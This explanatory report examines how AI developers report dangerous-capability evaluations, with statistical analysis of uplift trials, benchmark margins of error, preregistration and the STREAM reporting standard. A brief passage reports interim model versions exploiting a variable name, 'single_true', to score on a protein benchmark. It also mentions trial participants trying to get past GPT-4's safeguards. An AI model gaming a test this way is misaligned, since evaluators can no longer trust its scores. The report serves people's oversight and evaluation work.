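# How AI developers report dangerous-capability evaluations: raw data, preregistration and missing results

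## What these evaluations are and what a reader needs to check them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause large-scale harm. The usual subjects are biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and AI research done by AI. Companies that build the most capable models run these tests before they release a new one, often with help from outside specialists, and describe the results in a model report, which many call a system card or model card. People outside the company usually have little other evidence. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), who propose a reporting standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, note that these reports often leave out basic details of method, and without them a reader cannot tell a strong result from a weak one.

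CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, treats a capability as dangerous when it weakens an obstacle between a particular actor and a harm. A model may explain uranium enrichment very well, but a reader without centrifuges still can't enrich uranium. Ideally, then, an evaluation would compare what someone can do with the model to what they could do without it. Many tests measure something easier and use it as a proxy.

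### From a test score to a release decision

Developers write down in advance what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. The company does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards, then advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Company leaders can accept or reject the advice.

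The release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model followed this route. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, announced that after its latest tests the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Four weeks later it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold and released it with stronger protections, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains.

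The evidence was more mixed in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests for the High threshold, which concerns a novice trying to produce a known pathogen. Astra exceeded the cut-off on three. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High, and said that laboratory trials with human participants might later change that conclusion.

These rules change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. Anthropic (2026), whose comparable rulebook is the Responsible Scaling Policy, judged in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold concerning AI research, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective assessment than it would like. When staff have to judge a result instead of comparing it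 with a cut-off, an outsider needs to see much more of the evidence they considered.

### Three kinds of test and the records they leave

The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, sorts the common evaluation methods into benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled trials.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. For one of its biology tests, OpenAI gave Astra 322 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. The questions came from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk. Each listed four to ten statements, and the model earned credit only if it picked every true statement and no false one. A benchmark's raw data is a table of the answer and grade for each question on each run. It also has to include the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing effort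 the testers used to get the model's best performance. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and to compare across models, but no person takes part, so the testers don't learn whether someone could have used the answers.

In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and adapt as they go. The Frontier Model Forum considers this useful for exploring new risks and probing safeguards. It produces transcripts, logs of the model's tool use, and the experts' notes and judgments. There is often no natural denominator, so the result is easier to state in a sentence than as a percentage. OpenAI's expert-led cyber tests of Astra were similar, except that the specialists supervised without contributing ideas. They show how a one-sentence result can leave out important details. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build of the browser lacked some of the protections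 in the real product, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. OpenAI published both results. If it had published only the first, a reader could have discovered the missing protections only from the logs.

An uplift trial compares people who have an AI model with people who have only ordinary tools such as web search. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. The raw data has a line for each participant, giving their group, background, steps completed, time taken and whether they dropped out. It also includes their conversations with the model. The result depends heavily on which outcome the trial measures. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol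 for recovering a virus, and a laboratory trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect on completing a multistage task.

### Why the number of people or questions matters

Suppose 5 of 10 people succeed at a task with AI, and 2 of 10 succeed without it. The success rates are 50% and 20%, so the risk ratio is 2.5: people with AI succeeded two and a half times as often. With $a$ successes among $n_1$ people who have AI, and $c$ among $n_2$ who do not, the ratio and its approximate 95% interval are

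$$RR = \frac{a/n_1}{c/n_2}, \qquad RR \times \exp\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}-\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{c}-\frac{1}{n_2}}\right)$$

A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. Here the square root is 0.71 and the exponential is 4. Dividing and multiplying 2.5 by 4 gives an interval from 0.6 to 10. The trial is therefore compatible with a model that slightly hinders people and with one that makes them ten times as likely to succeed.

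If 50 of 100 people succeed with AI and 20 of 100 without it, the ratio is still 2.5, but the factor drops from 4 to 1.55 and the interval narrows to between 1.6 and 3.9. A report that gives only "2.5 times" fits both trials, though they should lead to very different decisions. The counts also help readers avoid confusing the ratio of success rates with the odds ratio. In either trial, the odds of success are 1 to 1 with AI and 1 to 4 without it, so the same results give an odds ratio of 4.

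For a benchmark the usual formula takes the score $\hat p$ and the number of questions $n$:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

A score of 70% on a hypothetical 33-question test has a margin of error of about 16 points either way, from 54% to 86%. If the company had set its danger threshold at 60% or 80%, this test could not show whether the model was above or below it. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions.

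This formula, known as the Wald interval, is itself unreliable for short tests. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes its results as poor and erratic when scores are very high or very low, particularly in small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points to the worst case: when a model gets everything right or everything wrong, the interval shrinks to nothing, as if there were no uncertainty left. A common replacement is the Wilson interval, which *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) uses for scores close to 0 or 1. With $z$ standing for the same 1.96 as before, its two ends are

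$$\frac{n\hat p + z^2/2 \pm z\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p) + z^2/4}}{n + z^2}$$

The confidence interval for the 33-question test runs from 53% to 83%. For a perfect score on 41 questions, it runs from 91% to 100%, whereas the simple formula gives a margin of error of zero.

The table shows the four biology tests for the High threshold as OpenAI reported them. The last column gives the result of applying the simple formula to the unadjusted score, assuming every question is independent.

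| Test | Questions | Threshold and its basis | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31%, from 36 virologists | 55.8% | 63.1% | 5 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54%, from 19 PhD scientists | 41.4% | 45.4% | 9 |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80%, from the experts' most common answers | 63.3% | 90.0% | 12 |
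| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4%, from 12 PhD experts | 48.4% | 63.5% | 8 |

On the 60-question test, whether Astra passes the threshold depends on how refusals are scored. Astra answered 38 questions correctly and declined, wholly or partly, to answer another 16. OpenAI counts these refusals as successes because safety training may be hiding knowledge the model has. This raises the score from well below the threshold to well above it. Erring toward overestimating the model's knowledge seems right, but a reader who saw only one of the two scores, without the rule, couldn't tell how much the result depended on it.

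TroubleshootingBench has a different problem, which is that its questions are related. The 156 questions come from 52 laboratory protocols, three from each, and a model that understands a protocol will probably do well on all three. If models always got all three right or all three wrong, the test would in effect have 52 questions. The margin of error would grow from 8 points to about 14, and the lower end of the interval would fall to 35%, just under the threshold. The true margin lies somewhere between the two, and calculating it requires the grade for each question. The correction can be large. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, a study of how models play games, accounting for related trials widened the intervals for individual models by a median factor of 4.1.

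A small test can still provide useful evidence. In one of OpenAI's cyber tests, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and its predecessor broke 1. That is a tenfold improvement, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4 to 72, so the direction is fairly clear but the size is very uncertain. Even this calculation is rough, because the risk-ratio formula assumes independent samples and both models attacked the same 22 targets. A proper comparison would match the results target by target, which requires each model's result on each target.

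### Four terms from open science

Preregistration is a dated record of what the testers will measure and how they will analyse it, made before anyone knows the results. McCaslin and colleagues give sample wording in which a developer has registered with an outside party that a score below 60% will count as strong evidence against a capability. Without such a record, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer set the threshold before seeing the score. This is of some concern for new tests, because their thresholds are still provisional. OpenAI, for example, expects to revise several of the thresholds it uses for the Critical level in biology.

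Data deposition means placing raw data in a repository that keeps it and lets others use it, openly or under conditions. A team that runs an uplift trial might give a university archive a file with one anonymous line per participant.

Missing results are test results that were never published, or were published only in part. If a company gives a model five biology tests and reports only the three with reassuring scores, the other two results are missing, even if the three published scores are accurate.

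OpenAI built three detailed scenarios to test Astra's biological safeguards, each with its own pathogen and type of attacker. It showed them to selected outside parties but keeps them from the public because it considers them an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm.

### Good tests, full reports and results that others can recompute

A reader of a model report may want to know whether the test was good, whether the company reported it fully, and whether someone else could recompute the result. A report can do well on one of these questions and badly on another, though they are easy to confuse.

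The quality of a test is separate from the quality of its reporting. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) call for instruments that give consistent results and whose findings hold outside the test. One of OpenAI's older protein benchmarks failed as a measure. The model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target from sets of five, without being told that each set contained exactly one. Some interim versions of the model worked this out from the name of a software variable, which included the phrase "single_true". OpenAI's staff noticed this in the transcripts, described it in the system card and retired the test. McCaslin and colleagues would accept a flawed test reported this candidly, since their standard grades only the reporting. Companies also sometimes run a careful trial but report it in only one line.

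A fully reported evaluation gives the number of questions or participants, the scoring rule, the elicitation, the baseline (usually a human score for comparison) and some account of which tests the company ran. To recompute the result, a reader also needs the records, such as individual grades. OpenAI gives the number of questions, protocols and experts behind TroubleshootingBench, which is enough to raise the worry about related questions but not to settle it. A statistician with the 156 grades could settle it in an afternoon. Rerunning the test is harder, because it requires the same version of the model, which may never have left the company, and sometimes private software. Recomputing requires only the records, so it is the only check most outsiders can do. Checking the records also comes before judging the test itself. For example, the flaw in the protein benchmark was visible in the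 transcripts but not in the score.

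## The trials OpenAI ran in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025

AI developers have published few trials with human participants, which cost far more than question sets. OpenAI published an early one in January 2024, when GPT-4 was its leading model. Anthropic published another in May 2025, as part of its evidence for releasing Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The main result of each trial depends on choices that outsiders cannot fully check.

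### How OpenAI tested GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 100 people. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience. The other fifty, whom OpenAI calls students, had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people in each cohort to use only the internet and the other 25 to use GPT-4 as well.

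Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Each task concerned a different agent, so a participant's five answers did not form a plan for any one weapon. Participants worked alone in supervised sessions of up to five hours, and the median participant took about three hours.

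An expert with a doctorate in virology gave each answer separate scores from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it included all the key steps), completeness (whether it included the details needed to carry them out) and innovation (whether it contained new approaches). The expert did not know which participants had used GPT-4. A second expert and an automated grader checked the scores. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

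A participant who missed an early step got no accuracy points for later steps in that part of the task, because in practice the early failure would have ended the attempt. Matthew Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that under this rule someone who makes one early mistake and gets everything else right scores about the same as someone who knows nothing. The rule suits a test of whether people could complete the whole task, but it is less suitable for measuring how much they learned from the model, since one early mistake can hide most of what they learned.

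On average, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than the experts without it. The students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher than those without it. OpenAI found no clear differences in innovation, time or difficulty.

The experts and students in OpenAI's GPT-4 trial used different models, so their results don't show that GPT-4 helped experts more. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the public version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. By one automated count, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, against 1% of the experts'. OpenAI also advised against comparing the cohorts because its students were older and better educated than it had intended. A later trial, described in OpenAI's *GPT-4o* system card,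 was better designed for this comparison. OpenAI randomly assigned both experts and novices to the internet, the public model or a research version without refusals. The card shows the pass rates in a plot.

### The dispute over statistical significance

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift" and that none of the differences was statistically significant. The claim about significance holds only after correcting for multiple comparisons.

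A researcher who tests a single difference at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no real effect. With 50 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the level by the number of tests, $m$:

$$\alpha_{\text{each}} = \frac{0.05}{m}$$

OpenAI compared the groups on five metrics for each of five tasks in two cohorts, which makes 50 comparisons. If it corrected for this by dividing the usual 0.05 threshold by 50, each difference would need a p-value below 0.001, meaning that a difference at least that large would turn up less than once in a thousand trials if GPT-4 had no effect. OpenAI does not state the number it used. None of the differences was significant after the correction, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if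 it had tested only that metric and so had not needed the correction.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had reviewed scientific papers for decades, argued that OpenAI had used the wrong test. Researchers use the Bonferroni correction to guard against fishing expeditions, in which someone tries many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and reports the one that worked. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis before it started, that people with the model would give more accurate answers. A single test of total accuracy would have addressed it, and according to OpenAI's own footnote, that test was significant. Marcus thought the company had done the opposite of p-hacking, probably through inexperience, by applying an unnecessary correction that made a real effect look like noise.

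The correction made an effect harder to detect. If GPT-4 raised scores by half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much participants' scores vary), an uncorrected one-sided test with 25 people in each group would detect the effect a little more than half the time. At the 0.001 level, the test would detect it less than one time in ten.

Marcus's other statistical arguments are weaker. He noted that on each of the five tasks, more experts with GPT-4 than without it scored at least 8 out of 10, and that five tossed coins all land tails only once in 32 tries on average. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the results are not independent. A few unusually good biologists in the GPT-4 group could have raised all five results.

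He also pointed to the formulation task, where 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the cut-off, compared with 1 of the 25 without GPT-4. The success rate was four times as high with GPT-4, but the approximate 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.5 to 33. If the five successes had been split at random between the groups, at least four would have landed in the GPT-4 group 17% of the time. Picking one task out of five after seeing the results is also something Bonferroni corrections are meant to discourage.

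OpenAI said little to defend the correction. It reported the corrected result but warned readers not to rely on it too heavily, explaining that many statistical methods aim to avoid false positives, whereas in safety testing a false negative may do much more harm. OpenAI said it kept the trial small to expose as few people as possible to hazardous information, and because its time and money were limited. These are good reasons for a small trial and for caution about significance tests, but they don't justify a strict correction, which makes false negatives more likely.

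The phrase "at most a mild uplift" also implies an upper limit on the effect, which a non-significant result does not establish. Readers need the confidence interval for that, and it depends on how much the participants' scores varied. If the standard deviation of the experts' average accuracy were 1.5 points, for example, the 95% interval around the 0.88-point gain would run from roughly zero to 1.7 points. Judging whether a gain of 1.7 points on a 10-point scale is mild requires knowledge of biology and weapons, and OpenAI acknowledged that it did not know how large an increase would be dangerous.

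### What a public preregistration would have settled

OpenAI's account of the study does not mention a preregistration, though it is detailed enough to include the fact that supervisors confiscated the experts' phones. Neither Marcus nor Walsh mentions one.

A short public plan would have settled the argument about the correction. OpenAI could have committed to using each expert's average accuracy over the five tasks as the main outcome, comparing the two expert groups with a one-sided test at the 5% level, and applying the correction only to the other comparisons, which it would treat as exploratory. Assuming the footnote's "total accuracy" refers to the experts, the main result would then have been positive, and OpenAI could not have called all its differences non-significant.

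OpenAI could instead have registered 50 comparisons of equal importance. The correction would then have suited the plan, and critics could have objected to the plan before anyone knew which side that would help. As it was, Marcus said after the results came out that total accuracy had obviously been the main question. He may well have been right, but OpenAI had listed five metrics without ranking them, so a sceptic could reply that he chose the one that had come out significant.

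The same plan could also have set the cut-off of 8 out of 10 in advance. OpenAI chose this score as a level of concern but does not indicate that it did so before grading. It also published results for other cut-offs, which reduces the worry about this choice. The findings were similar at 7 and 8, but at 9 and 10 too few people succeeded on most tasks for the analysis to be useful.

Preregistration could have forced OpenAI to commit to how large a gain it would treat as dangerous, though it would not have shown what the right threshold was. A company that fears false negatives might register that it will treat a model as safe only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the gain is below, say, one point. A small trial would produce a wide interval, so the company could not clear the model by recruiting too few people. The plan could refer to "average accuracy on five tasks" without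 revealing what the tasks are.

Marcus wanted a larger follow-up with experts and "a single preregistered test with no Bonferroni correction". Preregistration would only partly solve a problem Walsh raised. People will suspect a conflict of interest when a company pays for a study of its own model, but outside researchers usually can't get the unreleased or modified models that such a study needs.

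### Anthropic's weapon-planning trial

Few companies published trials of this kind in the following year and a half. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compares seven developers and lists one trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. OpenAI is among the six, presumably because the comparison covered the companies' newer models.

Anthropic describes its trial in about a page of the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while other participants also had one of the two models with its safeguards removed. Anthropic hired the participants through the contractors Sepal AI and Mercor, and staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

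Anthropic does not give the exact size of each group. It calls the trial controlled but does not say whether it assigned people at random or whether the graders knew who had used Claude. Elsewhere in the card, it calls the participants novices without describing their education. OpenAI had given all of this a year earlier, and it is hard to see how any of it could help someone build a weapon.

The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%. Anthropic divided the assisted scores by the control score to get an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. (The rounded scores give 1.68 and 2.52.) Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure.

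Anthropic judged these multiples against two thresholds. An uplift of 5 or more, "or raw uplift ≥ 0.8", would create significant additional risk, while an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to 2.8 to rule out the danger, and other tests had added to its concern. It released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections for models that may significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. It concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need these protections.

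The caution about Opus 4 was sensible, because the uncertainty was large. How large depends on the symbol ±, which Anthropic does not define. It could be the standard deviation among participants, a 95% margin of error for the average, or the standard error, which is about half of that margin. If $T$ and $C$ are the assisted and control scores, and $s_T$ and $s_C$ their standard errors, the approximate 95% interval for the multiple is

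$$\frac{T}{C} \times \exp\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\left(\frac{s_T}{T}\right)^2+\left(\frac{s_C}{C}\right)^2}\right)$$

The table applies this formula to each possible meaning, assuming nine people per group where group size matters. With groups this small, the true intervals would be somewhat wider.

| If ± is | Uplift from Opus 4 | Uplift from Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| the standard deviation among participants | 1.7 to 3.6 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
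| a 95% margin of error | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| the standard error | 0.8 to 7.5 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

For Opus 4, all three intervals include 2.8, so Anthropic was right that the trial could not rule out the danger. The conclusion about Sonnet 4 is less secure, because the trial puts that model below 2.8 with reasonable confidence only if ± is the standard deviation, and readers have to guess whether it is. Anthropic also had other evidence about Sonnet 4, including expert red-teaming, so its decision may have been correct anyway. It disclosed that the participants had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable, and it planned more testing.

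### Why a multiple needs its baseline and its rubric

A multiple doesn't show the success rate it started from. If a model raises people's chance of success fivefold from 0.1%, 5 people in 1,000 succeed instead of 1, whereas a fivefold rise from 20% means that everyone succeeds. Any threshold that treats these two cases alike needs further justification.

Anthropic did publish its baseline, which allowed Ho and Berg (2025), of the research group Epoch AI, to notice a problem with the upper threshold. Their paper, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, compared the biological evaluations of eight AI companies. They pointed out that the threshold, five times the control group's score of 25%, was 125%. If 100% is the highest possible score, the largest possible uplift was fourfold, so no model could have reached the threshold, however dangerous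 it was. They acknowledged that scores might be able to exceed 100%, since Anthropic does not give the range.

The alternative threshold, a raw uplift of 0.8, may also be impossible to meet. If it means the difference between the two scores, the assisted group would need 25% plus 80 points, or 105%. The two thresholds coincide when the control group scores 20% and the assisted group scores 100%, so Anthropic may have set them with a baseline of about 20% in mind, though this is a guess. Anthropic attributes the numbers to its threat analysis, but Ho and Berg could not find out where they came from.

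With so few people, a single participant can also change the baseline noticeably. If a control group of nine averages 25% and someone who scores 70% replaces an average member, the control average rises to 30%, and the uplift from Opus 4 falls from 2.5 to 2.1 although the model is the same. Walsh describes this sort of variation in an exercise by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which teams of three planned biological attacks with or without a chatbot. RAND added a team with a lot of experience of language models, and it scored almost twice as high as comparable teams. The researchers concluded that the make-up of a team mattered more than whether it had the chatbot.

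The rubric matters just as much. Suppose that, on a ten-step plan, a control participant gets steps 1, 3 and 5 right, and a participant with AI gets steps 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7. If every correct step earns a point, the scores are 3 and 6, and the uplift is 2x. Under a strict version of OpenAI's rule, where credit stops at the first missing step, the scores are 1 and 4, and the uplift is 4x. The same answers put the model below Anthropic's lower threshold under the first rubric and well above it under the second.

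Deloitte's rubric is unpublished and changed between rounds of testing. Anthropic reports that uplift from an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 1.53 under the updated rubric. Readers cannot simply compare multiples from successive system cards, because part of any difference may come from the grading. *Anthropic progress from our Frontier Red Team* describes that earlier round as small experiments with company employees and people from Sepal AI, and reports more cautiously that groups with Claude "seemed to outperform" those with only the internet.

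Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A detailed rubric for a bioweapon plan is nearly a list of what the plan must contain, and Anthropic gave its complete assessment to outside partners who tested the models before release. Ho and Berg accept that such concerns explain part of the missing detail but doubt that they explain all of it, since the range of possible scores is not dangerous information. They considered Anthropic's evaluations the most comprehensive of the eight companies' and the stricter safeguards largely justified, but they could not check the evaluations and had to take the company's word.

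Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) acknowledges that text-based trials are imperfect proxies for the ability to make a weapon, because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. It also reports a 2024 pilot in a real laboratory, with eight participants and fairly basic protocols. Anthropic saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people with only the internet. A high baseline like this leaves little room for uplift. If a control group already succeeds 80% of the time, even a perfect assistant can only raise the rate by a factor of 1.25. Anthropic rightly treated the pilot as weak evidence about uplift and helped to pay for a larger laboratory study.

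### What a reader can recompute

| Calculation | OpenAI, GPT-4 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average scores | OpenAI states it for each cohort | Yes, from the published averages |
| Uncertainty of that difference | Only with each participant's scores | Only by guessing what ± means and how many people were in each group |
| Number of people above a cut-off | Yes, for several cut-offs | No |
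| Significance without the correction | Only with each participant's scores; a footnote gives the outcome for total accuracy | No |
| Effect of a different scoring rule | No, because the tasks and rubrics are secret | No, because the rubric is secret |
| Comparison with the company's earlier trials | No, the GPT-4 study was the first of its kind | Only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic reports under the updated rubric |

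OpenAI does better on most rows. Its appendix names the tests it ran, and OpenAI directs readers there for raw data. With one line of scores for each participant, a statistician could repeat the disputed test, try other corrections and calculate the missing intervals without seeing any of the biology. Anthropic had three groups of 8 to 10 people, so it could publish a similar file in fewer than 40 lines, with each person's group, score and number of critical failures in their plan. Neither file would let an outsider regrade the answers, because that requires the tasks, the rubrics and the answers themselves, which contain the hazardous material.

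### Company trials in the 2026 reports

Anthropic continued to run uplift trials in 2026, using a virology task for Claude Mythos Preview. *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of the system card, reports an average score of 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 with the model working as an agent. The second score is about 2.5 times the first, the same multiple as for Opus 4 a year earlier. The two trials set different tasks, so the multiple alone can't show whether the models were equally dangerous.

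The card also reports that participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. This is more informative than a percentage, since a single critical failure can ruin a plan. But an average doesn't show how many plans had no critical failures, which is the most important figure. A group averaging 4.3 could consist entirely of people with four or five, or it could include one person with none.

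By June, Anthropic already treated its new model, Claude Mythos 5, as able to help novices make known weapons, a level it calls CB-1. Its main question was now whether the model had reached CB-2, which concerns new weapons and well-resourced teams. Anthropic judged that it had not, but called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, which concerns the more heavily safeguarded Claude Fable 5, likewise reports that Anthropic's assessments showed the model could give a malicious actor significant uplift.

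Trials on this harder question need specialists, who are scarce. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably did not reach CB-2, but found that the conclusion depended heavily on the judgment of a few experts. They wrote that there "may" have been fewer than ten, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Confidence intervals are of little use with so few people, and a reader needs the experts' reasons and disagreements. The reviewers found no sign that a third party had checked Anthropic's chemical and biological claims, and proposed giving an independent assessor all the non-public data behind the decision.

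Anthropic published enough detail about one task, designing RNA sequences, for the reviewers to raise a more specific objection. The card gives the time allowed to human participants and the model's computing budget. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, so the comparison may have understated what the model could do.

OpenAI, by contrast, stopped waiting for proof of uplift. In the *ChatGPT agent* system card, it says it lacked definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but would apply the safeguards for its High level anyway. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) classifies all three models in that family as High for biology and chemistry.

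In 2024 a non-significant result reassured the public about a model that was already on sale. Once a company has applied stricter safeguards as a precaution, it could cite a similar result as a reason to relax them. A trial with few enough participants will usually find nothing significant, whatever the model can do. The company would therefore need to state publicly, before running such a trial, how many people it will recruit and how large an uplift the trial must rule out.

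## Three 2025 model reports checked against a reporting standard

Model reports rely much more on benchmarks than on trials with participants. Benchmarks are also easier to describe fully with a checklist. In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published the STREAM standard, a checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks. That October, three of the group used it to grade reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had released in the spring.

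STREAM has eight authors, including staff of GovAI and METR, research organisations that work on AI policy and model testing, and of SecureBio, which wrote the virology questions that OpenAI gave Astra. They started from an earlier checklist by Luca Righetti, one of the eight, and received comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

### How the standard works

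STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: three on the threat a test relates to, nine on how the test is built and graded, three on elicitation, three on the model's performance, five on the baseline and five on how the developer interprets the results. Some criteria are alternatives. For example, a developer that used human graders has to describe them, while one that used a model to grade has to name the model and say whether anyone checked its grades.

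On each criterion, a report scores zero if it lacks any of the minimum items, half a point if it contains all of them, and a full point if it also contains all or most of the additional items listed for full credit. The table gives the criteria that matter most for checking a result. The row on human baselines combines three of them.

| Subject | Needed for half a point | Also needed for a full point |
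|---|---|---|
| Number of items | How many different questions the model answered | If they came from a longer test, its length and how the developer chose them |
| Uncertainty and runs | A confidence interval or similar measure | How many times the developer ran the test |
| Elicitation | A list of the prompting methods, tools and supporting software | Details such as the prompt design and the limits on time and computing |
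| Human baseline | How many people took the test, their qualifications, scores, time and resources | How the developer recruited and motivated them, the uncertainty of their scores, and any differences from the model's test |
| Falsification | Which results would have changed the developer's conclusion | Whether the developer preregistered this interpretation |

Under STREAM, a developer only has to state whether it preregistered. The standard's reporting template offers the choice "was / was not", and "was not" would apparently earn the full point. Under another criterion, the developer likewise only has to state whether it set its thresholds before or after running the test. A report could therefore get a perfect score even if nobody had fixed any rules in advance. The preregistration requirement may still be useful, since few companies will want to keep reporting that they did not preregister.

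McCaslin and colleagues give an example of what they would like to see. Before testing, an imaginary developer sends the British and American government AI institutes a list of five conditions. Meeting any three would raise the model's risk level. One condition is that the model raises novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. The public would learn of the list only after testing, but the developer could not secretly change it.

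STREAM also does not require raw data. A developer must publish summary statistics and one sample question with an answer, and may add a plot of the full distribution of scores. A reader could use these to calculate a rough margin of error, but not to correct it for related questions like those in OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench.

A developer also does not have to list every test it ran. Graders score only the benchmarks that appear in a report, so a company could leave out a badly documented one without losing points, and might raise its average. The criteria on interpretation offer some protection against this, because they require a short description of any other important evidence behind the company's conclusion.

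McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place, so information counts only if it is in the model report itself, even if a benchmark's original paper contains it. A developer may leave out hazardous details without losing points if an independent body confirms having seen them. They consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion that applies.

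### Grades for the three reports

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most benchmarks, two of the researchers worked independently and noted the passages that supported each grade. All three then met to settle disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote. Before finalising the results, they sent them to each company's safety team and considered its objections. For lack of time, only one person did the initial grading of the Gemini report.

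| Report | Benchmark | Criteria at least partly met | Criteria that applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended | 11 | 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench subset (the report's highest count) | 11 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology test and a weapons-knowledge test (the report's joint highest) | 5 | 19 |

OpenAI met 55% of the criteria for one benchmark and 36% for another in the same report, so it clearly knew how to describe the second more fully. Google DeepMind met at most about a quarter of the criteria.

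The companies also left out different things. All three used a version of SecureBio's virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for its results, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. Reed and colleagues also graded a hypothetical composite report, using the best grade that any of the three received on each criterion. It would have at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria and fully met 8. (The total is 23 instead of 28 apparently because they counted alternatives once.) Many of the gaps would be easy to close, for example by copying the number of questions or the experts' scores from a benchmark's original paper.

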